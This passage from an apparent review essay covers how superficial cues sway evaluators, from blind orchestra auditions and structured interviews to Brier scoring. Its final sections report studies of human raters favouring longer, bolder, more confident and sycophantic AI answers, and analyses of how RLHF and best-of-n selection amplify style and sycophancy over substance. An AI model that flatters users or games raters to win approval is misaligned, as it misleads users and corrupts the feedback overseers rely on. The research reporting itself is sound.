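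Prescribing another medicine, such as a cough suppressant or nasal spray, also recovers most of the lost approval. Some of these medicines relieve symptoms, so patients have a reason to be pleased. But I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018) reports that visits ending with another medicine took longer than those ending with an antibiotic, so a hurried doctor may still choose the antibiotic.

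### Payment for good ratings

American doctors and hospitals can have a financial reason to care about ratings. Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing programme offers hospitals more money for higher scores on a national patient survey. Health plans also use satisfaction surveys to evaluate doctors and set their bonuses. Fenton and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new low back pain, even though such scans often have little medical benefit. This fits the idea that doctors order tests to please patients, but practices that offer such bonuses may differ from others in many ways.

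The case for these payments is stronger for hospitals than for individual clinicians. A hospital's average score can reflect how well staff communicate and plan patients' return home, both of which may improve results. By contrast, Jerant and colleagues report that in most studies of primary care, satisfaction scores depend more on differences between patients than on differences between clinicians. For example, *Representation Matters* (2026) reports that patients in ear, nose and throat clinics gave doctors of their own gender an average of 97.8 for overall care and other doctors 95.0. Patients may communicate better with a doctor of their own gender, but doctors can't control which patients come to them.

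Chance also matters when most ratings are near the top of the scale. At the practice that Kambam and colleagues studied, the median clinician saw 172 patients with these infections in a year, which implies about 120 ratings. With so few ratings, a clinician's share of five-star scores would typically vary by about 2 percentage points through luck alone. The difference between patients who received an antibiotic and those who received only another medicine was about as large, so a bonus based on small differences in these scores would partly reward luck.

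## Which reforms make evaluation track substance?

An organisation that relies on ratings can hide misleading cues from its evaluators, standardise their questions and rating scales, score measured outcomes instead of impressions, or correct the ratings afterwards. Each reform has drawbacks and gives those being rated something new to exploit.

### Hiding the cue

Malouff, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, randomly assigned 159 university markers to grade a good talk by a student, a poor talk by the same student, or no talk. All then marked the same piece of the student's written work. Markers who had seen the good talk gave the written work higher scores than those who had seen the poor one, and markers who had seen neither fell in between. Removing names keeps a marker's impression of the talk from affecting the written mark,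 unless the marker recognises the work from an earlier draft. It also prevents markers from commenting on a student's progress, though a university can reveal the names once the marks are final.

Orchestras have tried something similar. Music directors at the major American orchestras used to pick most players, largely from the students of a few teachers. In the 1970s and 1980s, most of these orchestras began to advertise vacancies widely and to hide candidates behind a screen, at least in the early rounds. The jury knows each player only by a number. Some orchestras lay a carpet so that footsteps don't reveal the player's sex. At others, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then walk beside her, so that the jury hears the manager's footsteps instead of hers.

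Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used audition records from eight orchestras to test whether screens helped women. The simplest comparison suggested the opposite, since women did worse relative to men in screened rounds than in unscreened ones. Goldin and Rouse thought that screens might have attracted more women who were weaker players, though they could not show this from their data. They therefore compared musicians who had played both with and without a screen:

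| Share who advanced or were hired | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |
| Hired, out of the whole audition | 2.7% of 445 | 1.7% of 599 | 2.6% of 816 | 2.7% of 1,102 |

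The paper's most quoted claim is that screens raise a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. This figure probably comes from the top row, since 28.6% is about 1.5 times 19.3%. The paper also claims a severalfold increase in the final round, where the raw figures amount to four successes among 17 women with a screen and two among 23 without.

Goldin and Rouse then adjusted for the year, the instrument and other differences. They estimated that the screen's effect on women's chance of success, relative to men's, was 11 percentage points in these preliminary rounds (95% confidence interval −2 to 24), −24 in semifinals (−50 to 3) and 33 in finals (−2 to 69). The estimated effect on women's relative chance of being hired was about 1 point (−1 to 4). The intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

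Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman criticised people for making so much of such imprecise estimates. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* adds that the analysis of individual rounds involved at least eight tests. The only p-value below 0.05 was 0.042, which rises to about 0.33 when corrected for that many tests. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large standard errors and the contrary semifinal result in their abstract, but many people who cited them left out these caveats.

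The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) argues that imprecise estimates don't show that audition screens make no difference. It compares orchestras with the Hubble Space Telescope, where reviewers stopped seeing who had written each proposal for observing time. Women's proposals then succeeded more often than men's for the first time in 18 years of records, and more time went to researchers at lesser-known institutions. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O’Flaherty, 2020) found that orchestras hired more Asian musicians after introducing blind auditions.

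French data suggest why an average effect on women might be hard to find. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, studied competitions at 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021. Juries that could see the candidates tended to favour whichever sex usually plays the instrument, so men had an advantage on the trombone and women on the flute. Behind a screen, the minority sex did better. Parodi and colleagues think a woman who still plays the trombone at that level has survived tougher selection during her training. If American juries had the same habits, a study that pooled all instruments would partly average out two opposite biases. The main French analysis is fairly small, with 1,339 performances, and the screens were not randomly assigned.

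Hiding a candidate's sex removes bias in women's favour as well as bias against them. Reason describes an Australian trial in which more than 2,000 public service managers shortlisted applicants from résumés. Women were less likely to be shortlisted when the résumés hid their sex, apparently because many managers had been deliberately giving women a small advantage.

None of these studies measured how well the chosen people later did the job. A screen makes the jury judge only what it hears, which improves hiring if the hidden information was useless or badly overused. As an invented example, suppose a musician's true quality correlates at 0.5 with her audition and at 0.4 with her past record, and the audition and record correlate with each other at 0.2. A jury that hears only the audition picks the better of two players 67% of the time. A jury that also sees the record and weights both correctly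 does so 70% of the time. Hiding the record would improve the jury's choices only if the jury would otherwise weight it more than about three times as heavily as the audition.

Orchestras also don't use the screen in every round. In Goldin and Rouse's records, 84% of preliminary rounds were blind but only 17% of finals, and some candidates went straight to a later round. Finalists are presumably the closest in quality, which is when looks seemed to matter most in the experiment with pianists. Connections and stage presence can therefore still help a player who reaches a final without a screen.

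### Fixing the questions and scales

Unlike a screen, a structured interview lets the evaluator see the candidate but limits what the evaluator does with the impression. Campion, Palmer and Campion listed 15 ways to add structure in *A Review of Structure in the Selection Interview* (1997). A typical procedure goes like this:

1. The employer studies the job and lists the abilities it requires.
2. For each ability, the employer writes questions about what candidates have done in the past or would do in a given situation.
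3. Each question gets an anchored scale, which describes a poor, an average and a good answer. For a question about an angry customer, a 1 might be "blames the customer" and a 5 "finds the cause and offers a remedy".
4. Interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score each answer separately, before they discuss the candidate with each other.
5. A fixed rule, such as a simple average, combines the scores.

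Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones in the meta-analyses, though by how much is uncertain. One likely reason is that a fixed rule weights the answers the same way every time. For the average judge in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, the lens model equation without its last term gives an accuracy of 0.51. A rule that applied the same imperfect weights with perfect consistency would reach 0.64, which raises the chance of picking the better of two people from 67% to 72%. The real gain is probably smaller, because interviewers can still score each answer inconsistently.

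Evaluators can score qualities separately and still make an overall judgment. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls designing an interview for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had to score six traits one at a time, using factual questions about each recruit's past. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and add an intuitive score. By his account, the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the intuitive score did just as well as the sum. The intuitive score may have worked because interviewers gave it after collecting the relevant facts.

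A rubric for essays or performances lists the criteria and describes each level, much as anchored scales do for interviews. It gives little protection if one impression determines every score. Suppose a marker rates an essay on ten criteria, and the halo effect makes the errors in every pair of scores correlate at 0.8. Averaging the ten scores then reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent scores would.

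Kahneman found a partial remedy when he marked exams. He marked everyone's answer to the first question, then everyone's answer to the second, instead of reading one student's whole booklet at a time. His scores for the same student differed more from question to question. This made him less confident in his marking, but he concluded that his earlier consistency had been an illusion created by the first answer he read.

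*Mitigating the halo effect* describes an attempt to improve a ten-criterion rubric for music exams. Experienced assessors watched recorded performances and noted which features they had used to score each criterion. The project also collected the phrases they used to describe biases such as halo, and used both the notes and the phrases to write training and scoring guidance. Such guidance should help assessors agree on what each criterion means, but agreement alone wouldn't show that it reduced the halo effect. To test that, researchers could change one feature of a recording, such as the player's clothes, and see whether scores for intonation differ.

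Structured evaluation takes time to prepare, and it prevents interviewers from following up unexpected answers. Candidates can also see more clearly what earns marks. If a rubric awards marks for citing two sources, students will cite two whether or not they have read them. Fixed interview questions soon circulate among applicants, who can rehearse a story for each. Some coaching is harmless or even useful, since a candidate who knows what the interviewer wants may leave out irrelevant material. Coaching becomes a problem when people can learn to produce the listed feature without the ability it was supposed to indicate. Employers can rotate their questions, and exam boards can reward features that take skill to produce, but both changes make scores harder to compare from year to year.

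### Scoring outcomes

When work produces a checkable result, an organisation can score the result and ignore how the person sounded. The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 95% loses 0.05², or 0.0025, when the event happens and 0.95², or 0.9025, when it doesn't. Her average loss is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27. A forecaster who always says 70% loses an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The overconfident forecaster does worse even than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%, who loses 0.25.

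The same calculation works for any forecast. If an event happens with probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The second is zero when the forecaster states the true probability and grows with the square of any exaggeration, so forecasters do best by being honest. The rule penalises an overconfident adviser like Price and Stone's. If stocks rise 65% of the time, an adviser who says 80% gets an average penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.23 for one who says 65%.

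The best-known test of this approach is a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events, and the organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier rule. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions. Chang and colleagues report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that about an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each year of the tournament.

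Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that they stayed well ahead in later years. If they had just been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average, as the consistent wine judges did. Working with other good forecasters probably helped them too, so we can't tell from these results how much of their lead came from individual skill. Many were amateurs with no public reputation, so no one would have picked them out by their manner.

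Scoring forecasters on outcomes requires many questions. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 95% would still outscore one who honestly says 70% after ten questions 15% of the time, and after fifty questions about 2% of the time. The questions must also have clear answers that arrive soon, which excludes much of what governments and firms most want to know.

Forecasters can game the score by choosing easy questions. Honest forecasts of events that happen 95% of the time score 0.05 on average, so someone who answers only those questions will look far better than an equally honest forecaster who answers questions about 70% events. Organisers can prevent this by comparing people on the same questions. Giving a prize only for the best score encourages gambling. A forecaster who says 100% on five independent 70% events has a 17% chance of a perfect score, which no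 honest forecaster can match. Rewarding everyone in proportion to their score removes this incentive.

For teaching, the closest equivalent is how well students do in later courses that build on the first. At the Air Force Academy and Bocconi, this measure identified effective teachers whom student ratings had missed or marked down. It also makes teaching to the test harder, because other people usually set and mark the later exams.

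But the method is slow and imprecise. In the Academy's calculus courses, professors accounted for only about 4% of the differences between sections in later results. If the same holds elsewhere, an average over ten sections would correlate with a professor's true effect at about 0.54, and the better of two professors would have the higher average 68% of the time. Reaching 75% would take about 24 sections, which could take more than a decade to teach. The method also works best where the university assigns students at random and makes everyone take the later course. Elsewhere, a teacher could improve her results by persuading weak students to drop the subject.

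### Correcting the raters

Many organisations will keep using ratings because nothing better is available, but they can correct for differences between raters. Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025) did this in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*, using 263,460 teaching ratings by 15,862 students at the University of Girona in Spain.

Their model treats each rating as the sum of a teacher's usual rating, the student's generosity, details of the class such as the semester, and chance. Suppose Clara and David both rated the same three teachers. Clara gave them 5, 4 and 5, and David gave them 4, 3 and 4. Clara is a point more generous, so a teacher with many students like her would get higher ratings without teaching any better. The model can estimate every student's generosity from such comparisons across thousands of overlapping classes. Ayllón and colleagues estimated each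 student's generosity separately for male and female teachers, and defined the student's gender bias as the difference between the two estimates, relative to other students.

Each student rates few teachers, so these estimates are noisy. To find out how much students really differ in generosity, the researchers randomly split the teachers into two halves, estimated each student's generosity from each half, and measured how much the two estimates varied together. Chance errors in one half should be unrelated to those in the other.

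| Student trait | Spread of raw estimates (standard deviations) | Spread after removing noise | Share of the raw variation that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | 0.462 | 0.340 | 54% |
| Gender bias | 0.609 | 0.207 | 12% |

The last column follows from the other two and shows why generosity is much easier to correct for than bias. Estimates based on ratings up to 2020 predicted students' generosity in 2021 almost perfectly on average. Each extra point of predicted generosity went with 0.99 points of actual generosity, while each extra point of predicted bias went with only 0.49 points of actual bias. In other years, and at a university in Colombia, the forecasts of bias ranged from good to poor.

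The correction still matters to individual teachers. Among women whose students were predicted to be least generous to female teachers, 29.4% ended up in the bottom quarter of ratings, compared with 17.3% of women whose students were predicted to be most generous. After Ayllón and colleagues subtracted the predicted generosity of each teacher's students, the two groups' ratings had practically the same distribution. Some men also gain from the correction, because the mix of students disadvantages women in some courses and men in others.

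The method can't show whether women as a group receive unfairly low ratings. At Girona, the same students rated women 0.044 standard deviations lower than men, once age and job status are accounted for. This gap is bias only if the women taught as well as the men, which Ayllón and colleagues assume. A more serious limit for the problem of style is that the method corrects only for differences between students. If every student overrates smooth lecturers, smoothness will still raise the model's estimate of a teacher's quality, just as averaging the scores of more wine judges doesn't remove a bias they all share.

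Adjusted scores are hard to explain to a teacher who wants to know why her 4.2 became a 3.9. As a simpler alternative, Ayllón and colleagues propose warning administrators about courses where a teacher is likely to be at a disadvantage. Adjusting scores also requires the university to link each student's ratings over several years, so students must trust it with answers they may think are anonymous. A student who understood the system could rate most teachers harshly to make praise for a favourite count for more. The correction removes only a student's general generosity, so a teacher can still raise her adjusted rating by grading leniently.

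### Warning and training evaluators

Telling evaluators about a bias is easier than any of these reforms, but they still have to work out how much to correct. A marker who knows that untidy handwriting lowers scores doesn't know whether it has lowered this essay's score by half a mark or two marks. She may correct too little, or too much, as Oppenheimer's readers did with faint print. The Australian managers seem to have known that women had faced prejudice, and on average they favoured women.

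Training has sometimes worked better when it gave people practice and a method, as it did for Russell and Tao's markers of typed essays. The forecasters learned specific techniques, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, and then saw how their forecasts turned out. Interviewers and essay markers rarely get that feedback. An employer could provide some by comparing interview scores with later job results. An exam board could slip two copies of the same essay into a marker's pile, one in neat handwriting and one in untidy handwriting, and then show her the difference between her scores.

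## Do the same cues sway people who rate AI answers?

People rate AI chatbots' answers much as they rate essays. Some score one answer at a time, often against a rubric. Others see two answers to the same question, usually without knowing which models wrote them, and pick the one they prefer. Companies use records of these choices, called preference data, to rank models and train reward models, which predict human approval.

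An answer on a screen has no handwriting, face or voice, but its length, layout, wording, confidence and agreeableness can still sway a rater. Models change within months, so findings about how people react to AI answers should stay current longer than findings about how often an AI is right, though people's reactions may also change as they gain experience.

### Longer answers

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 American lawyers to judge AI answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. To have a standard to check these judgments against, they told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write three answers to each task, at an excellent, good and intermediate level of depth, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences between the answers were realistic.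 On some tasks the lawyers scored the three answers with a rubric written by experts, and on others they compared the answers in pairs.

| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Roughly equivalent validity coefficient | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

(We calculated the coefficients from the percentages with Dunlap's formula.)

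This appears to count against structured evaluation, which seems to work well in job interviews. One possible reason is that the rubrics didn't measure what the instructions had varied. When the lawyers scored answers of different quality on the same rubric item, the scores tied about three quarters of the time.

The other possibility is that the lawyers partly preferred answers for their length. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who liked long answers would have seemed to recognise quality. To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again with the length difference reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had the model write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400.

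| Pairs | Chose the excellent answer when it was longer | Chose it when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate (180) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good (120) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Once the weaker answers were longer, the lawyers chose them more often than not. To separate the two influences, suppose that being excellent adds Q percentage points to an answer's chance of winning, and that being longer adds L points or being shorter takes L away:

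50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. So the lawyers would choose the longer of two equally good answers about 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 56% to 71%), and the excellent one of two equally long answers 57% of the time (51% to 63%). That 57% is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, so much of the apparent advantage of preferences may come from length. But Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths only for preferences, so we don't know whether the rubric scores also depended on length.

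Even this test doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the longer versions were new answers and some may have contained more useful analysis. But if the lawyers were rewarding extra material, their preference for the longer answer should have grown with the difference in length. In the original comparisons, they chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart. They may have noticed which answer was longer but cared little about the size of the difference.

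Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose the supposedly better answer about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with twenty years or more. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or they may have a different idea of a good answer. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may also be due to chance.

Essay graders seem to favour length at least as much, since the longer of two SAT essays gets the higher score about 73% of the time. That figure comes from a correlation, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the length of the answers. But all of those answers came from an AI, so we can't tell whether the lawyers would judge a junior colleague's memo the same way. A cleaner test would be to pad both human and AI answers with words that add nothing.

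*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments of AI answers in seven languages. The table shows how often annotators rated the longer answer better overall, with ties counted as half.

| Language | Comparisons | Preferred the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 200 | 87% |
| French | 103 | 78% |
| Urdu | 200 | 69% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 64% |
| English | 1,242 | 61% |
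| Spanish | 86 | 58% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 58% |

These results are too limited to show that Hindi speakers like long answers more than Norwegians do. Only 15 annotators covered all seven languages, and just one judged each pair, so one person's habits could strongly affect a language's result. For example, annotators called the two answers equally natural in 95% of the French comparisons but only 2.5% of the Hindi ones. Each language other than English also had only about 20 questions. Mikhailov and colleagues say that the differences can't be attributed to language alone.

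The annotators rated relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety separately, as well as overall quality. They preferred one answer on one of these criteria and the other answer on another in only about 10% of comparisons. The halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would one answer really being better in several ways. The many ties also left few chances for preferences to conflict across criteria.

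### Bold text and varied vocabulary

On Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They can also continue the conversation before voting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They assumed that the odds of answer A beating answer B depend on how strong the two models usually are and how much the answers differ in presentation:

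log(odds that A wins) = β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ · (difference in presentation)

Here β is a model's strength and γ is the weight of a feature such as bold text. If good models simply use more bold, β should account for much of the link between bold and votes, and γ should measure the rest. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changes the odds of winning.

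| Feature | Considered alone | Allowing for other formatting | Also allowing for length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates for formatting shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so it is hard to say how much each feature contributes. The contribution of varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, is easier to separate because it is nearly unrelated to length. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect precise technical terms, which would be a good reason to prefer an answer.

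Each feature makes little difference to a single vote. Between two evenly matched models, one standard deviation more bold text raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. The handwriting experiments imply that a neat essay would outscore an untidy one about 70% of the time, but they compared clearly good handwriting with clearly poor handwriting, which may be a more noticeable difference than one standard deviation in bold text.

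Small advantages can still matter over thousands of votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, the model Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th place. When they also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

The votes can't show whether the new ranking is fairer. Models that use more formatting tend to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.60, but this may be because voters are swayed by bold text itself or because good models use it to organise good answers. Either would produce the same votes, because a vote records only which answer won. In lens model terms, votes show how much raters use a cue but not how valid the cue is.

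Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. If formatting were mostly a source of bias, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to these tests. For the 38 models they could match to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the index's correlation with the ranking was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Chance could explain these differences, so there is no evidence that the adjustments helped. Such tests also don't measure how clearly a model explains something to an ordinary user.

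Formatting can also be useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. Bold text may therefore resemble expressive lecturing, which can help students learn as well as please them. In a rough sorting of the questions by task, bold was most strongly linked to winning when users asked for advice (+38.9%) and had no detectable link when they asked for translations, where emphasis has little use. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend measuring any bias directly with an experiment that randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the content the same.

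Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. This resembles evidence that self-promotion loses influence in longer job interviews. People may rely less on appearance once they know more, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

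The one readability measure designed for French showed no detectable link between ease of reading and votes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that easily read statements seem truer. The colour experiments changed only how legible a sentence was, while a readability score also reflects an answer's words and sentences, and a harder text may contain more information.

### Confident wording

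In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people trust an AI more when it sounds sure. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, and each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each one, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm confident it is" or "It might be". They then chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer themselves later.

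In every language, participants relied more on strongly worded replies than on hedged ones. The table compares that reliance with how often two models from 2024 were wrong when they used strong wording, on a different set of exam questions.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
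| Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded answers were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Whether people rely too much on these answers, as the title claims, depends on the model. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Kiribati could sensibly accept a strongly worded answer from GPT-4o, since such answers were usually right. Accepting one from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, would be riskier. The wording did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, and Llama was about equally accurate whatever wording it used.

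In Rathi and colleagues' study, as in Sah and colleagues' experiments with human advisers, a cue that was a poor guide to accuracy affected whose advice people followed. But Rathi and colleagues measured reliance, not ratings, so we can't tell whether their participants would also have rated the confident answers higher. An experiment that directly compared trust in humans and machines would need to present the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI.

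People relied even more on plain statements such as "The answer is" than on replies that declared certainty. Expert witnesses, too, seemed to gain little from insisting they were certain.

Participants also relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones at every level of confidence, even when the replies were hedged. Japanese speakers often hedge by habit, so "I think" is weaker evidence of doubt in Japanese than in English. It makes sense to discount a polite person's hedges, but discounting an AI's hedges can be a mistake when the AI is likely to be wrong.

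Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI's answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found this by varying the length and confidence of explanations from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now outdated. People did respond sensibly to stated doubt, trusting an answer least when the explanation began with "I am not sure". Length has a similar effect in human evaluation, where people found longer explanations of psychological findings more satisfying.

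An AI's confidence may also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,364 participants became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's answer, especially if they also saw how confident the model was.

### Agreeable answers

An AI can also win approval by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, then chose which one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and the order of the conversations made no detectable difference.

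People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This recalls the students who enjoyed the Dr. Fox film but said they had learned nothing from it. Someone who wants a pleasant conversation may be choosing well, but an AI company would be wrong to take that choice as evidence of which AI gives the best advice.

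*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that people may dislike being challenged more than they enjoy extra flattery. Participants discussed their opinions with an ordinary AI, an "objective" one, or one of two sycophantic versions. They rated the objective AI lower on respect than all the others, at 3.66 versus 4.47 for the most sycophantic. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary AI on respect, satisfaction or trust. The ordinary AI may already have been so agreeable that more flattery added little.

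Grading seems similar, though the evidence that strictness lowers approval of a teacher is clearer than the evidence that generosity raises it. Patients were also less satisfied when doctors refused certain requests. In job interviews, flattery and similar tactics were only weakly linked to ratings. These comparisons are loose, because a grade or a prescription has consequences that a compliment from an AI doesn't.

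The objective AI may have been useful in a way that its ratings didn't reflect. Participants' odds of becoming less confident in their opinion were about five times as high after talking to it as after talking to the ordinary AI (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). Losing confidence is an improvement if the opinion was poorly supported, but not if it was right. Researchers could test which happened by using questions with known answers and checking whether people lost confidence mainly when they were wrong.

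## What changes when ratings train a model?

A voter's slight preference for longer answers affects one vote at a time, but if a company trains a model on such votes, that preference can affect everything the model writes. Training can also make the preference much stronger than it was in the voters.

### From votes to a trained model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

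1. People compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that reproduces these choices. The usual formula puts the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).
3. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting point.

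If the third step works perfectly, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e<sup>βr</sup>. Here β measures training pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

We can apply this formula to the American lawyers who judged legal answers. We estimated that they would choose the longer of two equally good answers 63% of the time, and the excellent one of two equally long answers 57% of the time. Suppose a reward model copied these preferences exactly, and the main model started out writing long answers half the time and excellent answers half the time, with length and quality independent of each other.

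| Training pressure (β) | Share of long answers | Share of excellent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 57% |
| 2 | 74% | 64% |
| 5 | 93% | 80% |

At β = 1, the model writes long answers as often as the lawyers would choose them. When β is higher, it writes them more often than that. Quality also improves, but more slowly than length increases.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a trait more common if the starting model's answers with that trait tend to earn higher rewards. Only the difference in average reward matters when training pressure is weak, but under strong pressure a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest, so agreement with false beliefs could become more common even if agreeing answers scored lower on average. The change is small if the starting model almost never shows the trait. In their experiments,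 rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the differences in reward shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up.

### Choosing the best of 100 answers

A company can also use a reward model without further training, by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. To see what this selects for, suppose that

rating = substance + style + noise

where the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 1. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1 + 1), or 1.5. The best-rated of 100 answers is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.76 points. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance. Substance accounts for 0.25/2.25 of it, or 0.42 points, and style for 1/2.25, or 1.67 points.

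| Number of answers to choose from | Average gain in substance | Average gain in style |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 2.57 |

Selecting answers by a flawed rating still improves substance here, but only by a third of the 1.25 points that someone who could see substance directly would gain by choosing from 100 answers. Even if the reward model learned from so many people that the noise vanished, the gain in substance would rise only to 0.56 points, and style would still gain four times as much, 2.24 points.

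Substance can fall if answers with more style tend to have less substance. In this example, it falls when the correlation between the two among the available answers is below −0.5. At −0.7, the best-rated of 100 answers would have 1.31 points more style than average and 0.20 points less substance.

### When rewards move effort away from substance

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how such a conflict arises when people respond to incentives. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary might willingly work 40 hours a week, half on basic skills, which a test can measure, and half on creative thinking, which it can't. Suppose the school then offers a bonus for test scores. Both kinds of teaching take the same effort per hour, but only teaching basic skills earns her extra money, so she moves all her time to basic skills and adds another ten hours. If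 each kind of teaching is useless without the other, we can measure their joint value by multiplying the hours. That value drops from 20 × 20 = 400 to 50 × 0 = 0, even though she works more and her students' test scores rise.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result of this kind for a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without those qualities, the best contract pays him a fixed sum and no bonus for finishing on time.

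The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. When the agent does some of both and random errors in measurement don't matter, their formula for the best reward on the measured task amounts to

value of an extra hour on it − (value of an hour on the other task × hours of the other task it displaces)

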